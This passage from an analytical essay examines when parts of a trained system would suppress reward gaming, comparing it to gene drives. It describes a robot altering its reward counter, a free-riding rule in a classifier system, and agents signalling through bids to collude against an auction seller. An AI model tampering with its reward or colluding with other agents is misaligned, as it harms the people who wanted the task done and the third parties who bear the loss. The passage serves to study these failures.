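- The gaming reduces the credit of most parts.
- Some of those parts can block the gaming at a lower cost than the loss it causes them.
- Training strengthens these parts because they block it.

Even then, the majority would protect its own credit, which helps the designers only if that credit reflects what they want.

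The litter robot does not meet these conditions, because altering the counter raises the reward for every part of its policy. Training would tend to remove any part that prevented the alteration. The classifier system in which rules share rewards comes closer to meeting them. The free rider there reduced each useful rule's reward by 7, so a useful rule would gain by excluding it if doing so reduced its own reward by less than 7.

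Separate rewards are not enough by themselves, as an inconclusive experiment by Farquhar and colleagues illustrates. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each had a limit on what it could pay, and the winner's reward was the difference between its limit and the price. Because each agent had the higher limit in half the auctions, both could profit by letting whichever had the higher limit win at a very low price.

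The agents tried several ways to coordinate, including an opening bid of 0.0001 to signal a high limit and 0.01 to signal a low one. Their rewards rose while they did this, but they never settled into stable collusion. If they had, neither would have had a reason to stop, because the seller would have borne the loss.

A driver harms many of the genes that could suppress it. When a model tampers with its reward, most of the harm falls on the people who wanted the task done. A change inside the model that protected those people would earn more reward only if the designers set up training to reward it.
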